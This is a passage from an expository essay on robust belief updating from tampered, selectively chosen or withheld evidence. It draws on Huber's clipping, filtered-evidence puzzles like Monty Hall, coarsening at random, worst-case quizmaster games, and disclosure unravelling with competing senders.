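| Reports, all saying "yes" | Honest source | 10% chance that each report is forged | 10% chance that the source is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.57 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 17 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 112 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12,600 | just under 9 |

The adversary can do slightly better than mimicry. With a single report, lying outright lowers the ratio to 2.57, compared with 2.85 under mimicry. With ten reports, we can treat the whole run as one message and apply Huber's equation to it, which caps the ratio at about 8.2. Every possible majority for "yes" has a ratio above this cap before clipping, so in the worst case ten "yes" reports out of ten should convince the agent no more than six out of ten.

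The expected Brier loss after ten reports is about 0.013 with an honest source, 0.051 with independent tampering and 0.100 with a possible capture. Further reports would reduce the first two towards zero, but the loss with a possible capture would never fall below 0.09, because the agent can learn at most what the source claims, and there is a 10% chance that this is a lie.

If an agent assumes independent tampering when the real risk is capture, ten identical lies from a captured source will lead it to believe the wrong answer at 12,600 to 1. Under the Brier rule, this mistake raises its average loss only slightly, from 0.100 to about 0.112, because the loss from any one belief can't exceed 1. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and the average penalty is about 0.99, compared with 0.69 for ignoring the source altogether and 0.35 for using the right limit. The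 difference matters for an agent that bets at its stated odds.

More reports from the same source won't raise the odds above 9 to 1, but a second source might. If two sources each have an independent 10% chance of being captured, and both send long runs of "yes" reports, the odds can approach 81 to 1. The agent therefore needs to know how many sources the adversary would have to capture separately, which it can't learn from the number of reports.

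### How many reports a robust test needs

When tampering is independent and below the blinding threshold, the agent can reach any level of confidence by collecting enough reports. The sample complexity is the number of reports it needs. Vallinayagam and colleagues define this as the smallest number for which the probabilities of wrongly choosing "yes" and wrongly choosing "no" add up to at most 1/10 in the worst case.

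In the running example, the agent needs 7 reports to reach this standard if the source is honest, 13 if the tampering rate is 10%, about 185 if it is 30%, and about 1,700 if it is 35%. The number grows without limit as the rate approaches 37.5%.

For other kinds of evidence, even very rare tampering can be expensive. The paper gives an example with three possible messages and a small number s:

| Message | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false |
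|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 − 10s | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 + 8s | 1/2 |
| C | 2s | 0 |

Message C is rare, but it proves the claim, so without tampering the agent can simply wait for it. An adversary with a tampering rate of about 2s can make C worthless by sending it as often when the claim is false as when it is true. The agent then has to rely on the slight imbalance between A and B. The number of reports it needs is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the Hellinger divergence, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If s is 0.001, a tampering rate of 0.2% multiplies the number of reports by about thirty.

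Vallinayagam and colleagues use this example to show that the sample complexity can be very sensitive to the tampering rate. As s becomes small, a proportionally negligible reduction in the rate can still change the number of reports needed from the order of 1/s² to a lower power of 1/s. They conclude that a simple formula for the sample complexity is unlikely to exist. They also show that if a test is designed for a rate slightly below the true one, the probability of one type of error can approach 1 as more data come in.

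These results describe limits, and the jump appears only when s is extremely small. When s is 0.001, lowering the tampering rate from 0.2% to 0.18% reduces the number of reports needed by less than a tenth. The paper also proves that if the tampering rate is no more than a ninth of the Hellinger divergence between the honest distributions, tampering raises the number of reports needed by at most a constant factor. In the running example the divergence is 0.4, so this covers rates up to about 4.4%.

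The same paper considers an adversary who can only delete messages. When tampering is well below the level that would blind the agent, this adversary is about as powerful as one who can only insert messages, up to constant factors and a slight increase in the rate. Constant factors can still matter. In the running example, deleting one report in eleven, always a correct one, lowers the ratio only from 4 to 3.5.

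### Adversaries that see the data first

In Huber's theory, the adversary tampers with each message without looking at the others. A stronger adversary waits until all the messages are in before deciding which to change. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that waiting gains it very little if the number of messages it can change has a fixed limit. An agent facing this adversary at a tampering rate ε needs as many messages, up to a constant factor, as one facing Huber's adversary at a rate slightly above ε.

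Clipping protects the agent by keeping every ratio between two limits. Changing one message can then shift the total log-odds by no more than the distance between those limits, however cleverly the adversary chooses the message. With enough messages, an adversary who can't look ahead will cause the same total shift as one who can if it tampers slightly more often.

The captured source is therefore dangerous because it can forge every message, not because it can coordinate its forgeries. An adversary who sees all ten reports but can change only one can produce ten reports of "yes" when the answer is "no" only if at least nine were already wrong, which has a probability of about 4 in a million.

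The limit on tampering has to be well below half the reports. *Robust detection in the presence of integrity attacks* (Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli, 2012) studies an attacker who knows the true answer and every report but can alter only some of the reports. An attacker who can alter five reports out of ten can always produce a five–five split. By choosing at random which of the surplus reports to alter, the attacker can also make the order of the reports uninformative.

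An adversary may also respond to messages as they arrive, without seeing those still to come. The test by Saha and Ramdas allows for this, and lets the agent stop whenever it has seen enough. The test works like a series of bets against a claim, which in the running example is that the answer is "no". The agent starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.57 for each "yes" and divides it by 2.57 for each "no". If the answer is "no", the next report is "yes" with probability at most 0.28, so the expected score after that report is no higher than the current one. Ville's inequality then implies that, if the answer is "no", the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Four reports of "yes" in a row raise the score from 1 to about 44.

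The guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses each forgery based on everything that has happened so far, as long as its chance of replacing the next report never exceeds 10%. If the adversary captures a source, this condition fails because the chance rises to 100%.

### Doing better when the worst case doesn't happen

Huber's limits are the best possible against the most damaging adversary, but they can waste evidence against a weaker one. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a test that tries to recover some of that evidence. Before each message, the test estimates the actual distribution from the messages received so far and uses the estimate to choose new clipping limits. The guarantee against false rejections holds no matter how bad the estimate is. As the agent demands stronger proof, the expected number of messages needed approaches the fewest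 that any test could achieve, even one designed with knowledge of the true distribution. This speed result assumes that the distribution stays fixed, so an adversary who keeps changing its behaviour could slow the test down.

Huber's test decides between two claims, while the new test checks a single claim against everything else. Rejecting "no" with the new test therefore means only that the messages don't fit "no", even after allowing for tampering, and they may not fit "yes" either.

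For a simple source, the improvement is small. Suppose the agent in the running example allows for the adversary who replaces only correct reports, at a rate of 10%, but nobody is tampering and the answer is "yes". The worst-case test gains an average of 2.2 decibans per report against "no". A test based on the true distribution would gain 2.3. The adaptive test has to learn the distribution first, and is proven to lose at most about 20 decibans over 100 reports by doing so. This bound grows slowly, but the adaptive test is guaranteed to be ahead on average only after a little more than 200 reports.

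## What should an agent conclude from a true statement that an adversary chose to make?

The agent should conclude only what follows from the adversary choosing to make the statement, which can be much less than what follows from the statement being true. The adversary in this section knows the answer and chooses which statement the agent hears, but the statement must be true.

Choosing which honest report to pass on can do as much damage as capturing a source. Suppose several honest sources in the running example have each reported, and the adversary must pass on exactly one report. With two sources, at least one is mistaken 36% of the time, so if the adversary passes on a mistake whenever it can, the report the agent sees is right 64% of the time. With three sources, it is right 51% of the time. With four or more, the adversary has a mistaken report available more than half the time. It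 can then pass one on exactly half the time, so that the agent learns nothing. Extra honest sources hurt the agent here because they give the adversary more reports to choose from.

### Updating on the speaker

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty boxes do. If the agent updates on each such sign as if no one had selected it, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the agent believe anything.

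Yudkowsky's answer is that the agent should update on the arguer having mentioned the stamp, so the likelihood ratio it needs is

P(this speaker says X | claim true) / P(this speaker says X | claim false),

which may be nowhere near the ratio for X itself.

His simpler example is a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with even prior odds. Each head is then one bit of evidence that the coin favours heads, meaning that it doubles the odds, and each tail halves them. Someone tosses the coin ten times and says truthfully that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses came up heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose those three:

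| How the speaker chose | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three tosses before seeing any results | 8 to 1 |
| Picked three heads at random, as he does whenever there are three | 1.4 to 1 |
| Named the first three heads | 1 to 8 |
| Named every head | 1 to 16 |

In the last two cases, the agent can work out that many of the other tosses were tails. (What an agent should infer from silence more generally is the subject of the next section.)

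A speaker's motives matter only if they affect what he leaves out. An experimenter who wants to show that a coin favors heads might keep tossing until heads lead tails by three, then report every toss. The agent can update on this report as if the number of tosses had been fixed in advance. The decision to stop depended only on tosses that the agent also sees, so given those tosses it is equally probable under both claims about the coin and cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

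*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome fact because an opponent picked it. Someone who knows a subject well has probably heard the best arguments on his own side, so he has no reason to take an opponent's fact as a sign of others he hasn't seen, and the blue stamp still counts as evidence. A newcomer who has heard only one side should be much more careful.

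### Three hosts and one open door

The best-known case of a true but selected statement is the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks door 1 of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 2 to show that there is nothing behind it. Should the contestant switch to door 3?

If a contestant who picked door 1 updates only on the fact that door 2 is empty, she will conclude that doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the prize. But as Yudkowsky points out, the answer depends on the host's procedure. If he always opens an empty door other than hers, and chooses at random when both are empty, door 3 has the prize with probability 2/3 and she should switch. If he would have opened door 2 whatever was behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, then door 1 has it and she should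 stay.

Even the first host has some freedom. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Total Evidence and Learning with Imprecise Probabilities*, write x for the probability that he opens door 2 when the prize is behind door 1 and he could open either. After he opens door 2, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is

x / (1 + x),

which is 1/3 if x is one half, but can be anything from 0 to 1/2. They propose that a contestant who knows nothing about x should adopt the whole range as her belief. Her belief then goes from exactly 1/3 to a range that includes 1/3, whichever door he opens, so she can predict that the evidence will make her less certain of her own probabilities. She can still decide what to do, because no value in the range is above 1/2 and switching never lowers her chance of winning.

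### Coarsening at random

Statisticians have a name for the condition under which an agent can ignore the speaker and update on the statement alone. A true statement about a question with several possible answers rules some of them out, so we can treat the message as the set of outcomes it leaves open. If y is the message and x the true outcome, the condition is that

P(y | x) is the same for every x in y.

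The message is equally likely to be sent whichever of the remaining outcomes is true. This is called coarsening at random, because the message is a coarser version of the truth.

Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that the condition seldom holds. It is guaranteed only if no two possible messages overlap, as when a questionnaire asks for a decade of birth and each year belongs to one decade. If there are two possible messages and they overlap, the condition fails unless the probability that the truth lies in the overlap is 0 or 1.

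In the Monty Hall problem, plain updating, which only rules out the opened door, is wrong for at least one of the host's two messages, whatever his habit is. If the contestant has picked door 1 and the prize is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2. Plain updating on that message is therefore correct only if he also opens door 2 every time the prize is behind door 1. But then he opens door 3 only when the prize is behind door 2, so a contestant who sees him do it should give her own door a probability of 0, while plain updating gives it 1/2.

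The condition does hold if something unrelated to the truth decides what the agent sees. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that picks a measuring instrument at random and reports its reading. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they treat the patients who remain in a drug trial as representative after others drop out. The assumption can fail even without an adversary. In one trial, physicians judged that the drug had affected the dropouts very differently.

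An adversary that knows the truth has a strong incentive to violate coarsening at random, and the agent may not be able to tell. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that messages alone can never rule out coarsening at random, as Grünwald and Halpern report. To detect that a speaker is choosing which true statements to make, the agent must also know something about the outcomes, such as how often each one occurs.

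The general remedy is a larger model that includes everything the speaker might have said and when he would have said it. Grünwald and Halpern admit that such a model can be hard to build. In a puzzle by the philosopher van Fraassen, a soldier called Judy Benjamin is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in Red or Blue territory, each of which has two halves. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half. She would hardly have thought in advance to list that message. A popular shortcut is to adopt the distribution that fits the message and is closest to her old one. But this makes Blue territory more probable whatever odds headquarters gives, unless they are even. Correctly updated beliefs average out to the prior over the possible messages, so the probability of Blue can't rise after some messages without falling after others.

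### A quizmaster who wants the contestant to be wrong

If the agent doesn't know the speaker's habits, it can prepare for the worst ones. Van Ommen and colleagues set this up as a zero-sum game. Chance draws an outcome x with a known probability p(x). A quizmaster sees it and picks a message y from a fixed list, with the restriction that y must be true. The contestant sees only y and states a probability for every outcome. Her expected loss is

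Σₓ p(x) Σ_y P(y | x) L(x, Q_y),

where the second sum runs over the messages that contain x, Q_y is what she states after message y, and L is the scoring rule.

In one example, a quizmaster sees the roll of a fair die and announces that it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. The only other message he could have sent is {3, 4, 5, 6}. Plain updating gives each number from 1 through 4 a probability of 1/4. The answer that does best in the worst case gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4.

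The quizmaster must send the first message when the roll is 1 or 2, but can send either message when it is 3 or 4. His most damaging strategy is to choose between them by tossing a coin. He then sends the first message for every 1 or 2 but only half the 3s and 4s, so after that message a 1 is twice as likely as a 3.

With the squared errors summed over all six outcomes, the contestant's expected losses are:

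| What she does | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 0.833 |
| Updates on the message alone | 0.750 |
| Gives the worst-case answer | 0.722 |

These figures don't depend on what the quizmaster does, so the worst-case answer beats plain updating against every quizmaster, even one who isn't hostile. Plain updating also requires an odd assumption about him, that he announces {1, 2, 3, 4} whenever he can. The true probability of a 1 after this message is 1/4 only in that case. Otherwise it is higher, up to 1/2.

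### Reverse coarsening at random

Van Ommen and colleagues characterise the quizmaster's best strategy under logarithmic loss by a condition they call RCAR, for "reverse coarsening at random". There must be a number q(x) for each outcome such that

P(x | y) = q(x) for every x in y, for every message y that he uses,

and the q(x) of the outcomes in any message on the list add up to at most 1. The first part means that an outcome is equally probable after every message that leaves it open. Ordinary coarsening at random compares outcomes within one message, whereas this compares messages that share an outcome. The second part matters only for messages the quizmaster never sends, and ensures that he couldn't gain by starting to send one.

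The first part holds because the loss under the logarithmic rule depends only on the probability the contestant gave to the true outcome. If she gave 3 a lower probability after one message than after the other, the quizmaster would send that message whenever the roll was 3. This would make 3 more probable after that message, so she would have to raise the probability she gave it. She can stop adjusting only when the two probabilities are equal.

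The condition also gives a quick way to solve the die example. An outcome that belongs to every message must keep its prior probability, because it is equally probable after every message and these probabilities must average to the prior. So 3 and 4 stay at 1/6 each, which leaves 2/3 to split between 1 and 2. For the same reason, the contestant's own door in the Monty Hall problem stays at 1/3.

The answer depends on what else the quizmaster could have said. If the other message had been {5, 6}, each number from 1 to 4 would have probability 1/4, because the two messages would not overlap. By symmetry, the same would be true if he could name any four numbers. An agent that hears "the roll is in {1, 2, 3, 4}" without knowing which other messages were possible can't apply the rule.

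### When the answer depends on the scoring rule

Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities whatever the agent wants to use them for. The worst-case method may not, because the most damaging strategy may depend on how the contestant is scored. For two kinds of message list, Van Ommen and colleagues prove that RCAR gives the quizmaster's best strategy under any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, subject to a mild technical condition.

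In the first kind, called graph games, each message leaves two outcomes open. In the second kind, called matroid games, the messages have an exchange property. If we remove from any message an outcome that a second message lacks, we can always replace it with an outcome found only in the second and get a message on the list. A list has this property if every message on it rules out a single outcome, or if it contains all sets of outcomes of a given size. The Monty Hall problem belongs to both kinds, which may be why people discuss it without mentioning a scoring rule.

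For any other list, the logarithmic and Brier rules lead to different strategies under some prior. (The theorem does not cover lists that contain redundant messages or split into separate problems.) The die game's list belongs to neither kind, but the two rules agree there because the game is symmetrical.

The logarithmic and Brier rules disagree in a version of the Monty Hall problem where one door has been split in two. The prize is behind door 1 or door 2 with probability 1/3 each, and behind door 3 or door 4 with probability 1/6 each. The contestant has picked door 2. The host opens either door 1 or both doors 3 and 4, never revealing the prize. Under the logarithmic rule, the contestant should give door 2 a probability of 1/3 either way. Under the Brier rule, the contestant should give it about 0.38 if the host opens doors 3 and 4, and about 0.28 if he opens door 1.

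The difference arises because the Brier loss is higher when the probability given to wrong answers is concentrated on one of them. Suppose the prize is behind door 2 and the contestant gives that door a probability of 1/3. If only one other door is closed, she has put 2/3 on a single wrong door and loses 0.89. If two others are closed, the 2/3 is split evenly between them and she loses 0.67. A host who wants a high Brier loss will therefore open doors 3 and 4 more often when the prize is behind door 2, and the contestant should allow for this.

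So what a cautious agent should believe sometimes depends on how it will be scored. The logarithmic rule is the strongest candidate for a default, because RCAR applies to it for every list of messages. It is also the right rule for a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests everything. Such a gambler should split her money according to the same probabilities whatever odds the bookmaker offers.

Van Ommen and colleagues accept that purely hostile informants are rare, but leave open how much caution harms a contestant in general when the quizmaster isn't hostile. In the die game it does little harm, because knowing the quizmaster's habits would at best reduce her loss from 0.722 to 0.667.

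### Cherry-picked coin tosses

The quizmaster chooses from a short list of messages, but real filtering often involves a choice among so many true statements that no one could list them all. *Deception by cherry picking*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a shortcut. Suppose the coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one really favours tails. Someone tosses it 2,000 times and shows the agent 100 of the results, 70 of which are heads. If the agent treats these as a random sample, it has 70 bits of evidence for heads and 30 against. The net 40 bits give odds of about a trillion to one for the wrong answer.

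The post conjectures that even when an adversary supplied the data, the agent should raise its log-odds by at least

the evidence at face value − the length of the shortest description of the data − a constant.

The discount here comes mainly from specifying which tosses the adversary selected. If the 100 tosses are scattered with no pattern, specifying them takes about 568 bits, since there are about 2⁵⁶⁸ ways to choose 100 tosses from 2,000. That is far more than the 40 bits of evidence, so the agent should give the sample no weight. If the adversary instead showed 100 consecutive tosses, the run could start in only 1,901 places, so the discount is about 11 bits. That leaves 29 bits of evidence, or odds of over 500 million to one. If the agent also subtracts 11 bits for the length of the run, the odds are still nearly 300,000 to one.

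An adversary could look for a selection that is easier to describe than a random scatter. If the coin favours tails, any particular set of 100 tosses has about a 1 in 13 trillion chance of containing 70 or more heads. The adversary would therefore have to try roughly 13 trillion sets to find one, and specifying one of those sets takes about 44 bits. That is slightly more than the 40 bits of evidence the sample appears to provide, so the discount is about the right size.

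The description has to list positions and can't refer to the results. Otherwise "the first hundred heads" would count as a very short description of a selection that appears to provide 100 bits of evidence.

The post offers no proof, and the conjecture can't be true for every adversary. Suppose the agent knows that the adversary shows the first 100 tosses if the coin favours tails and the last 100 if it favours heads. Seeing the first 100 tosses then proves that the coin favours tails, even if all of them are heads. Although the selection is simple, the adversary's choice of it reveals which side the coin favours.

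A weaker statement does have a short proof. If the claim is false, the discounted ratio has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching 2ᵏ, even if the adversary sees all 2,000 tosses before choosing. To prove this, we assign each possible selection s a codeword of ℓ(s) bits, so that no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(s)) over all selections is then at most 1. If the claim is false, the face-value likelihood ratio R(s) of the tosses in s has an expected value of 1 for each s, so the sum of 2^(−ℓ(s)) R(s) over all selections has an expected value of at most 1. This sum therefore has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching 2ᵏ. The discounted ratio of whichever selection the adversary shows is one term of the sum and can't exceed it, so the same bound applies.

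This limits how often an adversary can produce impressive evidence for a false claim, in the same way as the betting score of Saha and Ramdas. It doesn't give the agent a posterior, because the agent would also need to know what the adversary does when the claim is true. No program can find the shortest description of every selection, but the proof works for any code chosen before the tosses, so the agent can use one it can compute.

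## What should it conclude from what it is not shown, and does an opposing source help?

If an agent knows that a sender is withholding evidence, it should assume that the evidence is as bad for the sender's case as possible. If the sender may have nothing to show, silence is weaker evidence, but it should still lower the agent's belief in the sender's claim. The sender in this section can withhold evidence but can't forge it, and wants the agent to believe a particular claim whether or not it's true.

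### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can leave the box blank or put any true label on it, such as "at least three apples". The seller wouldn't profit from a false label, because buyers can count the apples later and hold the seller to a guarantee.

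Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and buyers start out assuming that a blank box holds the average, 50. A seller with more than 50 apples then earns more by labelling the box. Only boxes with 50 apples or fewer stay blank, so a blank box holds 25 on average. Once buyers realise this, a seller with more than 25 apples will use a label too, and the average falls to about 12. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when buyers expect a blank box to be empty.

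The same reasoning applies to vague labels. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the worst quality that fits the label, and the seller does best by disclosing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product gains nothing in equilibrium by holding any back. Let v(x) be the buyer's estimate of quality after seeing all the data x, and w(x) the estimate after seeing what the salesman chooses to report. The salesman could always report everything, so in equilibrium w(x) is at least v(x) for every x. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so w and v have the same average. Both conditions can hold only if w and v are equal.

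Milgrom acknowledges that the proof assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". The buyer must also know which way the sender wants to shift their beliefs. A sender who only wanted the buyer to be wrong would withhold a conclusive document whatever its contents, so the buyer could infer nothing from the sender's silence.

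A seller who can't prove a product's quality can sometimes guarantee the result. Grossman points out that buyers can't easily verify how well a car was built, but they can verify whether it breaks down. If buyers dislike risk, they will pay enough for a full warranty to make it worth offering, so they should be suspicious of a seller who offers less.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

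Unravelling stops early if a sender with bad evidence can pass for one with no evidence. Milgrom suggested modelling this but didn't pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation relies on investors not knowing whether the manager has any information.

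Suppose the prior odds on a yes-or-no question are even. With probability 0.7, whatever the answer is, the sender holds a document that proves it. The sender shows the document only if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "yes", the agent sees nothing with probability 0.3, and if it is "no", the agent always sees nothing. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to

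0.3 / (0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.23.

In the running example, this is nearly as strong as an honest report of "no", which would lower the probability to 0.2. Asking the same sender again adds nothing, because the sender either has the document or doesn't.

If h is the probability that the sender holds the document, the agent's belief after silence is (1 − h)/(2 − h):

| Probability that the sender holds the document | Belief in "yes" after silence |
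|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 |

As h approaches 1, the correct update approaches the worst-case reading of Grossman and Milgrom. Below 1, that reading is too harsh, though it isn't always worse than ignoring silence. When h is 70%, an agent that updates correctly has an expected Brier loss of 0.115, compared with 0.15 for one that treats silence as proof of "no" and about 0.16 for one that stays at 0.5 after silence. Under the logarithmic rule, treating silence as proof is a much worse mistake, because the penalty is infinite if the answer is "yes" and the sender had nothing to show.

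When quality varies by degrees, full disclosure returns more slowly. Suppose only 70% of apple sellers have counted their apples. In equilibrium, those who find 35 or fewer leave the box blank, and buyers value a blank box at about 35 apples, because many blank boxes come from sellers who never counted. If 99% have counted, the cutoff is still 9 apples. (In general it is 100s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of the share who haven't counted.)

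### Do people draw the inference?

Many receivers don't infer strongly enough that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested disclosure theory in the laboratory with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

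The researchers also asked participants what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions were strongly related to their own stated beliefs, but many receivers were too trusting about information they hadn't been shown. This suggests receivers went wrong mainly in interpreting silence, rather than in acting on their interpretation.

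Jin and colleagues found this when people didn't get repeated feedback. That limits the result, but readers outside a laboratory often don't get it either, since they may never learn what a source left out.

If a reader ignores silence, a sender can raise the reader's average belief without making a false statement, which is impossible with a Bayesian reader. In the document example, a Bayesian's belief in "yes" is 1 with probability 0.35 and 0.23 with probability 0.65, which averages to the prior of 0.5. If a reader stays at 0.5 after silence, the average is 0.675.

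Trusting readers can also make things worse for sceptical ones. Suppose every apple seller has counted their apples, but a fifth of buyers still assume that a blank box holds 50. If the price reflects the average of what buyers expect, sellers with 16 apples or fewer get a higher price by leaving the box blank. A sceptical buyer no longer knows that a blank box is empty, only that it holds 16 apples or fewer.

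### Why a weak argument can lower belief

An agent that expected strong evidence should lower its belief when it gets only weak evidence, even if the weak evidence supports the claim at face value. For example, a buyer who expected 50 apples should lower that estimate after reading "at least six", even though the statement is true.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the salesman's items of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything withheld is no better than the weakest item shown.

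The graded source from the section on tampering, whose "definitely yes" has a likelihood ratio of 40 and whose "probably yes" has one of only 2.1, shows how strong this effect can be. The sender holds several independent reports of this kind and shows the agent the most favourable one. Starting from even odds, the agent should then believe "yes" with these probabilities:

| Reports the sender holds | After seeing "definitely yes" | After seeing "probably yes" |
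|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

If the answer were "yes", each report would have a 40% chance of being "definitely yes", so a sender with five reports would have at least one of these to show 92% of the time. An agent that sees only "probably yes" should therefore conclude that the answer is probably "no". The sender is still better off showing that report than showing nothing, because the agent knows the sender has five reports and would take silence to mean that none of them favours "yes". That would lower the agent's belief in "yes" to about 0.001.

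This inference requires the agent to know roughly how many reports the sender could choose from. If the agent overestimates that number, it will treat a good argument as a sign that the sender's case is weak.

### When the agent guesses wrong about who would disclose

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows the sender's strategy. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, study what happens when a jury has to guess the strategy. They imagine a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. He may have a video showing him in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20 p.m. The video makes his innocence somewhat more probable, but he could have driven to the shop in time.

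The jury learns from the existence of the video and also from the defendant's decision to show it. If the jury thinks that guilty defendants are more eager to show such videos, seeing one may make it more confident that he is guilty. An innocent defendant who expects this reaction will keep the video to himself. A guilty defendant may expect the opposite reaction and show it. If the jury does think that only innocent defendants show such videos, it will wrongly conclude that he is innocent. Everyone has reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the others, but some of those beliefs are false.

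Suppose the defendant knows whether he is guilty, the prior odds are even, and the video exists for 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones. If the jury always saw the video when it existed, its expected Brier loss would be 0.24, compared with 0.25 without any evidence. In the mistaken case, the loss would be about 0.48. Admitting the video could lower the jury's expected loss by 0.01 or raise it by 0.23.

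Bull and Watson prove more generally that when the litigant privately knows much more than the document can show, the possible harm from misleading evidence exceeds the possible benefit. They use this result to defend a United States rule that lets judges exclude relevant evidence likely to mislead the jury. If the evidence is strong compared with anything its disclosure could reveal about the litigant, the jury will update in the right direction whatever it believes about his strategy.

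### Adding a sender with the opposite aim

Courts and debates rely on each side to bring out what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine this idea for information that the decision maker can verify. If she reasons strategically and knows enough about the question and the parties' aims, a single party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information, as in the apple example. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, even competition between parties isn't generally enough, but it can help her if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

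The document example shows who benefits. Suppose a second sender also has a 70% chance of holding a conclusive document, independently of the first sender. The agent's expected Brier loss depends on what the second sender wants and on whether the agent knows how to interpret silence:

| Senders | Agent updates on silence | Agent ignores silence |
|---|---|---|
| One who wants "yes" | 0.115 | 0.163 |
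| Two who want "yes" | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| One who wants "yes" and one who wants "no" | 0.075 | 0.075 |

When two senders have opposing interests, silence from both is equally likely under either answer, so an agent can ignore it without error and doesn't need to work out why they were silent.

An agent that already knows how to interpret silence gains more from a second sender with the same aim as the first than from one with the opposite aim. If the answer is "yes", the probability that both like-minded senders stay silent is only 9%, so their silence is strong evidence for "no". This requires that one sender's chance of having evidence doesn't depend on whether the other has it. If both always have the same document or both have none, the second adds nothing, and the agent would do better with an opposing sender.

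Opposition also helps less when each side can present only a little evidence. Suppose ten honest sources have reported, eight correctly and two incorrectly. If each side can pass on every report that favours it, the agent sees all ten and reaches odds of 4⁶, or about 4,100 to 1, for the true answer. But if each side can pass on only one report, the agent sees one "yes" and one "no" whichever answer is true, so it can't tell which answer most sources support.

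### When opposed senders can falsify at a cost

People can often falsify evidence if they are willing to take the trouble and risk their reputation. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari 2023) studies two fully informed senders who want opposite decisions and can misreport a number, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Without that penalty they would reveal nothing, and they would reveal everything if lying were impossible.

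The penalty for exaggerating limits how far a sender will go. Suppose the reported number measures how good a policy is, and any policy above zero is worth adopting. If adoption is worth 3 to a supporter and each point of exaggeration carries a penalty of 1, the supporter will exaggerate by at most 3 points. A report of +5 then proves that the true value is at least +2, so the agent should adopt the policy whatever the opponent reports. A report of +2 proves only that the true value is at least −1, which leaves the decision open.

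In the equilibria that Vaccari considers most plausible, each sender sometimes tells the truth and otherwise exaggerates. When the reports recommend different decisions, the agent knows that at least one sender is lying and that the truth is somewhere between the two reports. If the senders are in symmetrical positions, the agent follows whichever report is more extreme. It sometimes learns the exact truth, but the senders can also persuade it to make the wrong decision.

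In other equilibria, the agent always decides correctly. Vaccari argues that these are fragile because they require the agent to explain an unexpected report by assuming that a sender deliberately acted against his own interest. So when senders can lie, an opposing sender doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the truth. But making it harder for one sender to lie also leads the other to reveal more.

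### Two camps and no way to check

An agent that can't check what either side says may never find out which to trust. Suppose two groups of news sources disagree about every yes-or-no question. The agent knows that one group is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, but doesn't know which is which. Before either group has reported, both answers to each question are equally likely.

A reader who gives group A a 90% chance of being the reliable one should believe its answers with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A reader who gives it a 10% chance should believe the same answers with probability 0.26. Further disagreements between the groups don't bring these readers closer, because the reports are equally probable whichever group is reliable. Both readers are updating correctly, but they will go on finding different groups believable.

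Readers who disagree about which group to trust can move closer to agreement by checking some of the answers independently. A reader can compare a news story about a new law with the text of the law, or wait for a court to publish its ruling. Suppose both readers check three answers and find that group A was right each time. The sceptic's belief in A's other answers rises from 0.26 to 0.73, while the supporter's rises only from 0.74 to 0.80. No number of conflicting reports could bring their beliefs together like this, but the result assumes that the groups are as reliable on questions nobody can check as on those that readers can.

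## What does the best strategy of a limited adversary look like?

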